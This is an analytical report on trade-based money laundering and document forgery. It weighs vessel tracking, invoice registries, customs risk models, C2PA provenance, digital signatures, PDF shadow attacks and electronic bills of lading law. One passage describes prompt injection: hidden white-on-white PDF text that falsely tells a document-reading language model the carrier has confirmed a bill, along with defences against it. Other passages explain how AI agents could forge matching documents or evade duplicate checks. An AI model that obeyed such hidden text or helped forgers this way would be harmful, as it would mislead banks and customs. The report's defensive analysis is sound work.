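A bill of lading names a ship, two ports and a date, and a bank can check all of them against tracking data. If a bill says a container left Shanghai on 1 March and reached Rotterdam on 10 March, the ship would have had to average almost 50 knots over roughly 10,500 nautical miles, more than twice the speed of a normal container ship.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) guide to vessel checks, *Financial crime risk controls* (31 July 2026), recommends concentrating on higher-risk goods, routes and countries. It describes document-based checks during normal processing and a deeper investigation when defined warning signs appear. For example, a bank might study a ship's movements for an oil deal but not for an ordinary container of taps. According to an ICC commentary on the guide, investigating every sea shipment would cost a lot and could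 create considerable noise without catching more crime.

The guide also recommends that every bill of lading carry the ship's IMO number, an identifier that stays with the ship when its name or flag changes. This would cut the false matches that banks get when they screen ships by name. It would do less to stop forgers, who can look up a real ship's number in public databases.

According to the guide, banks never receive the transport documents for most shipments, and even with the documents, a bank needs outside data or specialist help to spot transfers between ships or changes of flag.

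Tracking data also produces false alarms. India Shipping News' *Beyond KYC*, an article that promotes vessel checks, says that jamming and false satellite-navigation signals affected more than 24,000 vessels over three quarters. Many of those crews were presumably doing nothing wrong, so a bank that treated every odd track as suspicious would delay a lot of legitimate trade.

The more serious weakness is that a forger can copy a real voyage, much as paper traders do, but without needing anyone else's documents. Shipping lines let customers track a container online by its number, so an AI agent could plausibly find a suitable voyage and write a full set of matching documents within minutes.

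Tracking works best against careless forgeries, like the scrap-metal bills that shared one container number, and AI makes such mistakes easier to avoid. The shipping line's own booking record is much better evidence because it shows who shipped the goods, who should receive them and which bill the line issued, and a more convincing forgery doesn't change it.

### Finding an invoice financed twice

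Lenders can discover that a trader has borrowed twice against one invoice by sharing records, but they don't want to reveal their customers' business to competitors. Singapore's Trade Finance Registry, which banks there launched in June 2023, uses hashing to find duplicates without sharing the documents. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Banks submit these strings, and the registry looks for matches.

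Whether a registry detects an invoice financed twice depends on which details are hashed. First Brands allegedly sold one invoice to two factors at very different amounts. The registry would miss the duplicate if the hash included the amount, but would catch it if the hash covered only the seller's name and the invoice number. According to Global Trade Review's *Singapore's anti-fraud trade registry eyes expansion*, banks hash "select document information", which leaves unclear how much a fraudster could change before the registry missed the duplicate.

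AI could weaken this check quite easily. An agent that edits PDFs can give the second copy a new invoice number, so even the narrower hash fails to detect the duplicate. The lender would have to ask the buyer which invoice is real.

Global Trade Review reports that the registry has grown from 14 banks to more than 40. An executive at DBS, which jointly led the project, called it a "huge success" and said it had highlighted several possible cases of duplicate financing, but gave no number. Market sources told the publication that some large lenders did not use the registry routinely and that it received too few transactions to detect duplicates reliably.

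Low use reduces matches disproportionately, because a match needs both loans against an invoice to be in the registry. If banks registered half of their deals at random, both loans would be there only a quarter of the time. A fraudster who knew which banks didn't register could avoid a match much more often by borrowing from them. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Trade Finance Registry* page says the system will capture transactions outside Singapore only once it connects to similar systems abroad.

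The registry has since addressed the copied voyage by adding a check that compares a bank's data on a bill of lading with information from shipping companies. Rahmat Lim's *Trade Finance Registry and SGTraDex launch Bill of Lading Genuineness Check* reports that about 70% of the participating banks were due to use it, and that SGTraDex, the data exchange behind it, wanted more carriers to join. House bills from small forwarders will probably not be covered until those forwarders take part. A carrier that knowingly issued a false bill could also confirm it as genuine.

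### Choosing which shipments to open

Opening a container is a strong check on its papers, but customs can open very few. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) found that about 40% of the 90 countries in its comparison physically inspected less than 5% of shipments. Many customs services use hand-written rules to choose which shipments to inspect, and researchers have tried to replace these rules with models trained on past inspections.

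One of the best known is DATE, a 2020 model that the World Customs Organization released. It analyzes the importer and the goods together. Another model, GraphFC, also links each declaration to others with the same importer or tariff code. It first learns patterns from all the declarations, including uninspected ones. It then trains on the inspected ones to predict whether the importer understated the value and how much extra revenue an inspection would bring in.

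Singh and colleagues tested both models on import records from three unnamed countries. They hid 95% of the inspection results from the models, to imitate a customs service that inspects 5% of shipments, and then had each model rank a later year's declarations. The table shows what officers would have found by inspecting the 1% of declarations that each model ranked highest. The second column, calculated from the published results, estimates what they would have found by choosing at random.

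| Country | Undervalued, per 1,000 chosen at random | Undervalued, per 1,000 chosen by DATE | Undervalued, per 1,000 chosen by GraphFC | Recoverable revenue found by DATE | Recoverable revenue found by GraphFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 45 | 45 | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| B | 25 | 152 | 401 | 10.5% | 17.1% |
| C | 95 | 803 | 869 | 15.8% | 17.0% |

DATE and GraphFC both did far better than chance, but the results varied widely between countries. In country A, 955 of every 1,000 inspections would still have found nothing wrong. The paper's headline increase of up to 252% in the share of fraud found comes from country B, when officers inspect the top 5%. In country A, DATE was slightly better than GraphFC at that inspection rate.

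The results on unfamiliar importers matter more for laundering, because launderers often use new companies. In country B, almost half the importers were missing from the training data. Among their shipments, 539 of every 1,000 declarations in GraphFC's top 1% were undervalued, compared with 66 for DATE. In country A, GraphFC did worse than DATE, with 49 compared with 66.

These models use declared data such as the importer, tariff code, value and quantity. They don't process the invoice itself, so a more convincing forgery doesn't change the score. A launderer could still get a low risk score by declaring normal figures.

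A bigger problem with using them against launderers is that Singh and colleagues counted only undervaluation as fraud and trained GraphFC to favour shipments that would bring in extra duty. The importer of the overpriced taps overpays its duty, so a model trained to recover revenue may well rank that shipment near the bottom. The hit rates are therefore some evidence of how well such models detect under-invoicing, but almost none of how well they detect over-invoicing.

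The test was also a simulation on old records. In real use, customs learns only about the shipments it opens, so a model trained on those results can keep flagging the same kinds of shipment and miss other fraud. Opening a small random sample as well would help reveal fraud the model misses.

There is less evidence from actual use. Tunisian customs announced a machine-learning tool in May 2026 that scores shipments by goods, origin, declared value, import history and company profile, according to iAfrica, but the announcement describes what the service hopes to achieve. McKinsey's *Using advanced analytics to improve performance in customs agencies* describes a customs agency in a G20 country that hired about 200 auditors, carried out about 2,000 audits a year and found very few violations. The agency then built two models to choose audit targets better. McKinsey is a consultancy that advises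 on such projects.

The accounting firm PwC reports that US customs did 465 audits in the 2025 fiscal year, 48 more than the year before, and recovered far more money. PwC suggests that data analytics may have improved the targeting. But tariffs rose sharply in 2025, and higher duty rates would increase the amount recovered per audit even if targeting had not improved.

Lithuania checks customs declarations against X-rays of the cargo. The WTO's *Smarter Screening* describes its system, DIRVA, which reads the number on each railway wagon, finds the matching declaration, and marks suspicious areas of the scan. Analysts have up to 30 minutes for a train of about 60 wagons, so the system ranks the wagons by risk and the analysts decide which to open. It cost about €2.2 million and took two years to build.

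AI-generated documents don't weaken X-ray checks of cargo, because editing the declaration doesn't change the scan. An X-ray could show that a wagon declared as full of taps is empty, but not that the taps cost $20 rather than $50.

### Too few confirmed cases

Trade-based laundering rarely leaves a record, unlike undervaluation that an inspector finds, so it is hard to train a model to detect it or measure how well the model works. FICO's *Challenges in Countering Trade-Based Money Laundering* states that American institutions filed 7,044 reports of suspected, not confirmed, trade-based laundering between 2014 and 2018, including a related currency scheme called the black market peso exchange. They filed more than 9.6 million suspicious activity reports of all kinds in the same period.

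Researchers sometimes make up for the shortage of reliably labelled transactions by generating artificial ones. *Tide* (2026), for example, is a program that generates transactions for testing laundering detectors. The labels are certain to be correct, but a model that does well on such data has learned to find what the data's designers think laundering looks like. Whether the data is real or artificial, a detector trained on known methods may miss new ones.

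Others flag unusual records and leave confirmation for later. *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (2025) describes software that groups similar trade records, picks out those that fit badly, and gives customs a watchlist. It proposes checking the flagged shipments against seizure records from Port Klang in Malaysia in early 2026. Without that check, nobody can say how many of the flagged shipments were illegal.

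False alerts add to the cost of anti-money-laundering work. *Tide* cites estimates that American institutions spend $4.8 billion to $8 billion a year on this work, which yields fewer than 700 convictions. That is at least $6.9 million per conviction, though the spending presumably also deters some laundering. *BlazingAML* (2026) attributes part of the burden to rule-based monitoring, which produces many false alerts as payments grow more complex.

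### Links between companies

A company that looks normal on its own may look suspicious when examined with its trading partners. Suppose an importer, its supplier and a freight forwarder have different names and directors but share a phone number. Money goes from the importer to the supplier, then to a consultancy, and back to the importer's owner, with an invoice for each payment. Software that treats companies and accounts as points and payments as lines between them can find this loop without reading the invoices.

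AI can give each company its own website, history and correspondence, which removes some of the clumsier links between companies. Launderers still have to make payments, because the money eventually has to reach someone in particular. They can lengthen the chain or add more accounts, but they have to obtain those accounts. Ownership is easier to hide than payments. OFAC has noticed more tanker fleets consisting of a single ship, which leaves investigators with no other ships to link to it.

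According to FATF's horizon scan, criminals could in the future train models on ordinary payments, such as payrolls or trade settlements, and generate sequences that statistically resemble them. They could also use AI to study published lists of warning signs and avoid each one. A realistic payment pattern would make individual transfers look normal, but it would probably do less to hide money moving in a loop.

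Links between documents can also reveal forgeries. In FATF's example, a bank's software matched a customer's shopfront photograph to an earlier counterfeit. The bank needed an archive of earlier forgeries and a reason to ask for the picture, but it did not have to prove from the pixels that the photograph was fake.

AI could weaken checks that look for matches with an earlier counterfeit, because a forger can now ask for a different shopfront each time, though many won't bother. These checks also work only within the bank that holds the earlier counterfeit.

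That limit also applies to payment networks. *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (2025) points out that most network methods assume one party can see all the transactions. If the companies in the loop above use three banks, each bank sees only some of the payments. The paper proposes a way for banks to search for laundering together without revealing their transaction networks to one another.

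### Banks sharing what they know

Singapore's COSMIC platform lets banks share information about customers who show enough warning signs to cross a set threshold. Six large banks, including DBS, HSBC and Citibank, have used it since April 2024, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026). The platform covers three risks, one of which is the misuse of trade finance. WongPartnership's *Consultation Paper on the FI-FI Information Sharing Platform for AML/CFT* describes the legal protection for this sharing, without which banks would risk breaching secrecy and data-protection laws.

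Sharing records between banks could matter more as forgery gets easier. A launderer might tell one bank that a payment is for taps and another that the same customer sells ceramic tiles, and AI can write a complete set of documents for each story. Neither bank would find a contradiction in its own files, but they would see it if they compared them, however good the forgeries were.

The results so far are encouraging but vague. Fintech News Singapore reports that COSMIC has led banks to file more suspicious transaction reports, close "a significant number" of accounts and help identify suspicious networks. Nobody has published how many accounts the banks closed, how many belonged to launderers, or how many involved trade. The Monetary Authority of Singapore plans to expand COSMIC to more banks and more kinds of risk within two years, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands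 Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026).

Closing an account does not prove that its owner did anything wrong. If one bank shares a mistaken suspicion with five others, an honest exporter could lose access to all of them. The authority acknowledges this risk and warned banks before the launch not to rely solely on information from COSMIC.

More suspicious transaction reports also help only if someone acts on them. In its evaluation of Singapore, FATF (2026) praised the country's cooperation and its new ways of sharing data. But it found that the financial intelligence unit passed on 11% of the reports it received, mostly to investigators, and that 17% of those led to an investigation, or roughly 2% of all reports. More than 80% of laundering investigations began with complaints from victims of online fraud, and FATF found significantly fewer investigations into trade-based laundering.

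Launderers can also avoid the six banks. Adding more banks partly solves this in Singapore, but a trade normally has a bank at each end, and one of them is often abroad.

### Language models that read the papers

Banks and companies increasingly use language models to read trade documents. *How a global medtech firm is using AI in trade finance* (Messenger, 2026) describes tools that the software company Komgo supplies to Siemens Healthineers, a maker of medical scanners. One drafts a letter of credit from an invoice or purchase order. Another compares the clauses in a new letter with Siemens Healthineers' policies. A third answers questions about the company's data, which has saved staff time on routine reports.

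These tools save clerical work, but they process a document's contents as if they were true. A model that reads the overpriced tap invoice will correctly extract 5,000 taps at $50, and a letter of credit drafted from that data will contain the same false price. A human clerk would probably copy the price too, but with these tools it may then pass through several automated steps before anyone looks at it.

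An ICC commentary from March 2026 is more hopeful, saying that models trained on past trades recognise patterns that fixed rules miss, and that fixed rules flag many harmless mismatches. It gives no measurements and acknowledges that the data are patchy and the models' decisions can be hard to explain. AI models have also performed poorly on altered receipts, which is a reason for caution.

A forger can mislead a language model by putting text that a clerk won't see in a PDF, such as a false statement, in white letters on a white background, that the shipping line has already confirmed the bill of lading. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the document as text, and may confuse the two. There appears to be no published test of it on the tools banks use for trade documents.

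A bank can limit the damage from instructions hidden in a file's text by having the model read an image of the page instead. Comparing the image with the text could expose the instructions, which would be strong evidence against the sender. The bank can also stop the model from approving anything. The model would only extract the ship, container, price and parties, and ordinary software would look these up in outside records. This could make outside checks cheap enough to run on many more shipments, though someone would still have to deal with the false alerts.

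Manders (2026), in *Bespoke bank AI reignites digital trade fragmentation concerns*, reports that speakers at a September conference in Singapore expected banks to tailor AI to their own data, policies and risk appetite, so each bank may end up with a different tool. A forger whose documents are rejected by one bank could then submit them to another, whose software has no record of them.

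## Digital signatures and provenance standards

A bank that doubts a bill of lading can ask the carrier, if it finds the right contact and has time to wait for a reply. If the carrier signs the file digitally, the bank can check the signature without contacting anyone. AI companies also attach signed records to files, but to show that a model made or altered the content.

People often confuse these two aims because both are called provenance. A label marking the tap invoice as AI-made shows the bank how it was produced, while the manufacturer's signature shows who issued it. An honest manufacturer may use AI to draft an accurate invoice, and a forger may type a false one in a word processor, so a bank can't infer either fact from the other.

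### How C2PA attaches a history to a file

The main standard for recording a file's history comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has over 300 members. Each record contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as that someone created or edited it, a claim that ties the assertions together, and a digital signature that makes later tampering evident (C2PA, 2025). Every record must also include a list of actions and a "hard binding", usually a hash of the file, so if anyone changes the file, it no longer matches the record.

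Suppose an exporter sends customs a photograph of the two casting machines in its workshop. A camera that supports the C2PA standard signs a record when it takes the picture. If someone crops the picture, the editing program adds a record that names the original as its source. If an AI model then adds a third machine, the program can mark that step as AI editing. According to C2PA, this lets viewers tell a human-made original from a later AI edit. But it works only if every program used supports the standard, and the exporter chooses the programs.

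A valid record is not evidence that the content is true. C2PA acknowledges that its checks establish only that the record is well-formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer is on a trust list. The signer is often the maker of the camera or software, not the person using it. A valid record on the tap invoice might therefore prove which program produced the file but not who used it. A related standard, JPEG Trust, can add the identities of people and organisations (Rosenthol, 2025, *Collaborative PDF*).

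*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) calls C2PA a promising idea but warns against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures or legal evidence. An invoice that supports a loan or a customs declaration is similar to both.

### Watermarks and missing labels

C2PA records are usually attached to files as metadata, which C2PA notes that social media platforms and other services routinely strip out. An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it is in the content itself. Software changes many pixels very slightly, and a detector can later read an identifier from the pattern. That identifier can be used to retrieve a stored copy of the signed record.

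If there is no watermark either, a service can search for the record using a fingerprint, a summary of how the content looks. Fingerprints find near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result. This method works poorly for invoices, since two invoices from the same seller may look almost identical and differ only in the amount.

Watermarks also suit photographs better than text. Image watermarks adjust pixels, and a PDF that stores its words as characters has none. Watermarks for AI-written text favour some words over others, but a container number or a price cannot be varied in this way.

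The absence of a label therefore doesn't show whether a document is genuine. A forger can take a screenshot, print and scan the page, or use an open-weight model that adds no label. An AI agent may alter the document with an ordinary editing program, and a person can do the same without AI. When OpenAI added C2PA metadata to GPT-4o's images, The Decoder pointed out that users might remove it and that seeing it required a special tool.

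The presence of a label is also weak evidence of fraud. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are forged, half of the forgeries are made with tools that add labels, and a fifth of those keep the label. That gives ten labelled forgeries. If honest companies used AI assistants for 5% of the other 9,900 documents, 495 genuine documents would also be labelled, and only about one label in fifty would point to a forgery. That share would fall as more companies used AI for office work. A label is more informative on something that no honest issuer would generate with AI, such as a photograph of a factory floor.

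### The European Union's labelling duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires generative AI providers to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read, and to provide a way to detect the mark. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Providers that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The duty is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on fraud.

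Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. The code asks for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that fits the code's description of the metadata. Signatories also promise not to strip existing marks from user-uploaded files, as far as technically feasible.

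IPTC acknowledges that no current technique meets the law's requirement that marking be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Checking a watermark currently means trying each provider's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to build a way to direct checkers to the right detector.

It is unclear how the marking duty applies to altered trade documents. The European Commission (2026) requires a mark when an AI edit changes the meaning of an image, which should cover changing the total on a scanned invoice. It exempts translation, format conversion and the removal of visual noise, and it excludes source code and short sequences of numbers. If an AI agent writes a script that replaces $100,000 with $250,000 inside a PDF, its direct output is code and one number, so the exclusion might apply. But the Commission also says an agent must mark altered content that people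 will read, and its examples don't make clear which rule would apply to the finished invoice.

Labels under this law are not meant to identify a document's issuer. The Commission's guidance states that the duty concerns how content was made, not "who created the content", and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Even if every provider complied, a bank could not tell from the label whether a carrier had issued a bill of lading.

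### C2PA and PDFs

Trade documents are mostly PDFs, and C2PA's support for them is incomplete. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Supported file formats* lists PDF as read-only in the open-source library that many developers use, so programs built on it can check a provenance record in a PDF but can't add one.

According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, in August 2026 the company began automatically attaching C2PA metadata when customers use generative AI in its products, including Document Cloud, its PDF business. Customers can't turn this off. Documents are generally covered, although support varies by application, and Adobe cannot control whether other companies' software keeps the metadata.

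ISO 32008, a standard for using C2PA records in PDFs, was still a draft in late 2025. ISO's *Authenticity of information* gives 27 August 2025 as the end of a comment period. That October, Rosenthol, an architect at Adobe, told a PDF industry meeting that more than 20 proposals for new actions still needed discussion and that work remained on encrypted files and certifying signatures, which let an author specify what changes others may make later. C2PA has since added support for plain text documents.

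A company can already prove that it issued a PDF by signing the file digitally, which the format has supported since 2000.

### How a signature works

The issuer creates two linked keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. To sign an invoice, its software calculates a hash of the file and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient's software recalculates the hash, uses the public key to recover the original hash from the signature, and compares the two hashes.

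An example with small numbers shows why changing the amount breaks the signature. Suppose the tap manufacturer signs only the invoice total. Its public key is the pair 391 and 3, and its private key is 59. In place of a real hash, it uses the remainder after dividing the total by 391, which is 295 for $100,000. The manufacturer then raises 295 to the power of 59 and divides by 391. The remainder, 158, is the signature.

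Without knowing the number 59, the bank cubes 158 to get 3,944,312 and divides by 391, which leaves a remainder of 295. Dividing the $100,000 amount by 391 leaves the same remainder, so the signature is valid.

A forger now changes the total to $250,000 but keeps the same signature. Dividing the new total by 391 leaves a remainder of 151, but the signature still gives 295, so the bank's software rejects the invoice. To pass the check, the forger would need a signature whose cube leaves a remainder of 151 when divided by 391, and with keys of realistic size only the holder of the private key can find one.

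The toy hash is seriously flawed because a total of $249,753 also leaves a remainder of 295 and would pass. Real systems hash the whole file with functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found two inputs that give the same result. Anyone can also work out the toy private key, because 391 is 17 times 23. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long that nobody knows how to factor.

If the manufacturer itself inflates the total to $250,000, it can sign that figure too. The signature is 179, and the bank's check succeeds.

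### Tying the key to a company

A valid digital signature proves that whoever holds the private key signed the file. Anyone can create a pair of keys and claim that they belong to a shipping line, so the bank also needs to know whose they are. A certificate authority, a company that checks identities, issues and signs a digital certificate that links a public key to a name. The bank's software checks that the authority is on a list it trusts and that the certificate had not expired or been cancelled when the file was signed. Someone then has to check that the certificate names the company they expected.

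US importers generally have to keep their records for five years, and the certificate behind a signed invoice may expire in that time. A trusted timestamp, which is a signed statement from a separate service that the file existed at a given time, lets an auditor confirm that the certificate was still valid when the issuer signed. C2PA and the EU's signature standards both support trusted timestamps.

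There are several ways to apply these steps to trade.

| Tool | What a valid check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic seal | A named organisation sealed this file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the contents are true |
| Verifiable credential | A named issuer made a particular statement about a company or shipment | Whether the issuer checked the facts |
| vLEI | A registered legal entity, or someone authorised to act for it, holds this key | Who ultimately owns the entity, and whether it is honest |
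| Signed certificate of origin | A chamber of commerce or ministry issued this certificate | Whether the factory's records were true |

An electronic seal is an organisation's equivalent of a personal signature. Under EU law, a qualified seal, which has to meet the strictest requirements, creates a legal presumption that the data are intact and came from the organisation named. Anyone who disputes this has to prove otherwise. The presumption does not extend to the origin of the goods that the data describe.

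Under a World Wide Web Consortium standard, a verifiable credential is a signed statement that its subject can carry and show to others. A chamber of commerce could sign a credential stating that a shipment of taps is Malaysian. The exporter would hold it and pass it to the buyer, and customs could check the chamber's signature and whether the chamber had withdrawn the credential, without having to phone the chamber. Some formats also let the exporter reveal the origin while hiding the price.

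The verifiable legal entity identifier, or vLEI, builds on the LEI, a 20-character code that identifies a legal entity. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the codes, authorises certain firms to issue vLEIs. One of these firms gives a tap manufacturer a signed credential, and the manufacturer gives another to its export manager. When the manager signs an invoice, a bank can follow the signatures from the manager to the manufacturer, to the firm that issued its credential, and to GLEIF. If the manager leaves, the manufacturer cancels the manager's credential without affecting the others.

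A plain Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) gives much less protection than a digital signature because it is public. A forger can copy a real manufacturer's code onto a false invoice in seconds, but cannot sign with the manufacturer's key. Many small exporters also lack an LEI because they have never needed one. The few million entities that have LEIs got them largely because financial regulators require them for certain kinds of trading.

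AI agents that send invoices or place orders for a company will also need credentials. The Commission points to digital wallets for people and a proposed version for businesses, which could hold signed proof of an agent's identity and authority. A supplier could then reject an agent that claims, without proof, to represent a known buyer.

### Unsigned papers, stolen keys and honest-looking shells

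A forger who cannot fake a digital signature can leave it out if the recipient accepts unsigned documents, and most recipients have to. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* notes that most certificates exchanged today are unsigned. The same is almost certainly true of commercial invoices.

Signatures do little against forgery until nearly all of an issuer's documents carry them. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 genuine bills of lading from one carrier, along with five unsigned forgeries. If the carrier signs 60% of its bills, 400 genuine bills are unsigned, and one unsigned bill in 81 is a forgery. If it signs 99%, one unsigned bill in three is a forgery, and there are only 15 for the bank to query. A carrier can make its signatures useful sooner by announcing that it signs every bill after a certain date. Banks can act on one large carrier's announcement long before small forwarders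 sign anything.

Thieves can also steal a private key, or the login to an online service that signs for a company, and issue documents that pass every signature check. The company can cancel the certificate, but banks must still work out which of the documents already signed are genuine. If the theft happened on 5 March and the company reported it on 10 March, a bank can trust documents with a timestamp from before 5 March and should query the rest. Without timestamps, the thief can backdate new forgeries to February.

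Attackers also target certificate authorities. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates in other organisations' names. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. A recipient's software will accept such certificates until someone removes the authority from its list of trusted authorities.

A launderer's shell company is a real legal entity, so it can obtain a certificate, a seal or an LEI in its own name without stealing another company's credentials. The LEI system asks companies to report their corporate parents, but a company owned directly by individuals can report that it has none, so the database may not reveal who is behind a shell. First Brands, the car-parts group accused of selling inflated invoices, could likewise have signed those invoices with its own credentials.

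Lookalike names are a related weakness. A company like those that impersonated BP and Total in Singapore could sign with a valid certificate in its own, similar name, and a hurried clerk might see a green tick and not check the name. Software that compares the signer's identifier with the one on file for the real company would catch this, if the bank had dealt with the real company before.

Digital signatures still have some value against dishonest companies. A shell company that signs 40 false invoices leaves 40 records that it can't easily disown, all tied to one identifier that banks and customs services can search for. Signatures are less useful against a carrier or agent that willingly issues false documents.

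### Shadow attacks on signed PDFs

Software can also fail to detect that a signed PDF has changed. A signature covers the file as it stood at signing, so it can remain mathematically valid after a program appends new material. The PDF viewing software has to check whether the addition is harmless, like a second signature, or changes what the reader sees.

In 2021, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum described shadow attacks, which change what a signed PDF displays while its signature still appears valid. The attacker prepares a PDF with hidden content, has someone else sign it, and then adds a small update that reveals the hidden content or replaces what the signer saw. In one version, an image covers the hidden text, and the update removes the image. In another, the update swaps a font for one that draws different digits, so a 1 becomes a 2. The researchers found that 16 of 29 PDF viewers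 were vulnerable, including Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader.

An exporter could attempt this with a certificate of origin. Suppose the exporter prepares a certificate that shows "China" as the origin, and a chamber of commerce agrees and signs it. The exporter then updates the file to reveal the hidden word "Malaysia". The chamber could confirm that it had signed the file, and only a comparison with its own copy would expose the change. The attack depends on the exporter preparing the file, so the chamber can prevent it by creating the PDF itself from the exporter's data.

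Adobe, Foxit and other companies changed their viewers after the researchers reported the problem. The researchers also released a tool that checks a document for hidden content before someone signs it. But in 2021 the same group showed that attackers could alter the visible content of certified PDFs by adding comments or further signatures, and more than half of the 26 applications tested were vulnerable. In 2019, the group had used simpler methods to bypass the signature checks in 21 of 22 desktop viewers.

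The fixes protect someone who opens the file in an up-to-date viewer, but a bank's document system may use an older library to check signatures and a separate program to extract the text, and the two may not process the same version of the page. A safer system would extract only the version that the signature covers and reject any file with unexplained additions. Attackers have little reason to tamper with signed files while banks accept unsigned PDFs.

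### Trials by customs services and banks

Customs services and regulators have tried parts of this approach but have published few results. In 2018, U.S. Customs and Border Protection tested digital origin records for imports under the North American and Central American trade agreements. In December 2022 it started another test that lets importers identify manufacturers, sellers and shippers by LEI or by one of two other business identifiers. These identifiers may help customs recognise a company whose name is spelled in different ways. However, they are not signatures, so an importer could enter a real manufacturer's LEI on a false declaration.

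Southeast Asian governments have moved past trials. Under their regional trade agreement, the issuing authority can send a certificate of origin electronically to customs in the importing country, and all ten countries then in ASEAN had joined the exchange by 2020. Exporters never handle the version customs relies on, so they have no opportunity to alter it. This is arguably better protection than a signed PDF because customs does not have to decide what to do about a missing signature, but it does not help against false production records.

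Banks have used the vLEI mainly outside trade. The European Banking Authority included it in a pilot for the disclosure reports that banks send to the regulator. The senders in that pilot are a limited number of supervised institutions that the regulator already knows, so verifying them is much easier than verifying an unfamiliar exporter making a first shipment.

None of these projects appears to have published how many forged documents it stopped or how often genuine ones failed the check. False failures matter to banks because the signature on a genuine invoice can break if the certificate expires or the file is re-saved, and someone then still has to phone the seller.

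## Electronic trade documents and the law behind them

A carrier can sign a bill of lading digitally, but anyone can copy the signed file, and every copy carries an equally valid signature. This is harmless for an invoice but a serious problem for a negotiable bill of lading, because the bill's lawful holder can claim the cargo and two people could hold identical files.

### Why the bill of lading stayed on paper

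Suppose the importer buys the $100,000 of taps under a letter of credit. The carrier gives the manufacturer a paper bill of lading, and the manufacturer exchanges it for payment at a bank. The paper then goes to the importer's bank, which releases it once the importer pays. The importer hands it to the carrier's agent at the port and collects the container. Whoever gives up the paper also gives up the claim to the taps, so the importer's bank can safely pay before the importer does.

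Emailing a file can't transfer rights to goods the way handing over a paper document can, because the sender keeps a copy. English law, which governs many shipping contracts worldwide, also did not let anyone possess a purely electronic record, so handing one over could not transfer those rights.

Paper bills of lading are also vulnerable to fraud, because carriers often issue three originals in case one is lost and deliver the cargo to the first person who presents one. Banks normally insist on the full set, but a trader who keeps one back may be able to collect the goods or borrow against them again.

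The first electronic platforms appeared in the late 1990s. Guy, in *The electronic bill of lading and the architecture of trust*, explains that they got around the law with a rulebook, a contract in which all users agreed to treat the electronic record as if it were paper. Guy is general counsel of the Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA), which large container lines founded to set common standards. A rulebook binds only the companies that have signed it, so the carrier, both banks and the importer had to join the same platform. If the importer went bankrupt, a creditor who had never signed might dispute who owned the taps.

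### Control instead of possession

In 2017 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted the Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records (MLETR), a template that countries can enact as their own law (UNCITRAL, 2018). Its central idea is that the law should treat a person with exclusive control of an electronic record as possessing the equivalent paper document.

The electronic record must contain everything the paper version would have to contain. The platform must also use a reliable method to single out one record as the authoritative one, keep it intact, establish that one person has exclusive control of it, and identify that person. Transferring control then has the same legal effect as handing over the paper.

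For the taps, the carrier would create the bill on a platform and give control of it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would transfer control to a bank, which would pass it to the importer's bank. That bank would pass it to the importer, who would surrender the bill to the carrier. Any of them could still print or email a copy, but the copy would not entitle anyone to the taps.

The model law does not prescribe a technology. A central database can qualify, and so can a blockchain, a ledger shared across many computers so that past entries are hard to change. A court deciding whether a method is reliable can consider the platform's rules, its security and how often independent auditors examine it. A method also counts as reliable if it worked in practice, so a party cannot escape a deal by pointing to a theoretical flaw in the software.

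Users can convert an electronic record to paper and back. The new version must state that it replaces the old one, which then loses its effect.

### The UK's Electronic Trade Documents Act

The United Kingdom's Electronic Trade Documents Act took effect in September 2023. It applies to documents that a person must possess to claim something, such as goods or payment. Its examples include bills of lading, warehouse receipts, and bills of exchange (written orders to pay).

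An electronic version qualifies if a reliable system distinguishes it from copies, protects it against unauthorised changes and prevents more than one person from controlling it at a time. The person in control must be able to prove that they control it, and must lose control when they transfer it. Reading the document doesn't count as control, so a platform can show the bill to customs without giving customs any claim to the goods.

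The Act gives an electronic trade document the same effect as paper. Its reasoning differs slightly from the model law's, because it states that a person can possess such a document, whereas the model law treats control as a substitute for possession. English judges can therefore apply centuries of case law on possession without changing it.

The Act matters for the few documents in the set that carry rights. It does not cover the tap manufacturer's commercial invoice, the packing list or an ordinary certificate of origin, because nobody needs to possess those to claim anything. Companies could already send them electronically, so forgers can already alter them as PDFs.

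### Which countries have followed

As of 1 September 2026, UNCITRAL (2026) listed 13 countries with laws based on the model law: Bahrain, Belize, China, France, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Mauritius, Papua New Guinea, Paraguay, Singapore, Timor-Leste, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the Emirates, the law applies only in certain jurisdictions. China is the most important of the 13 because it exports more goods than any other country.

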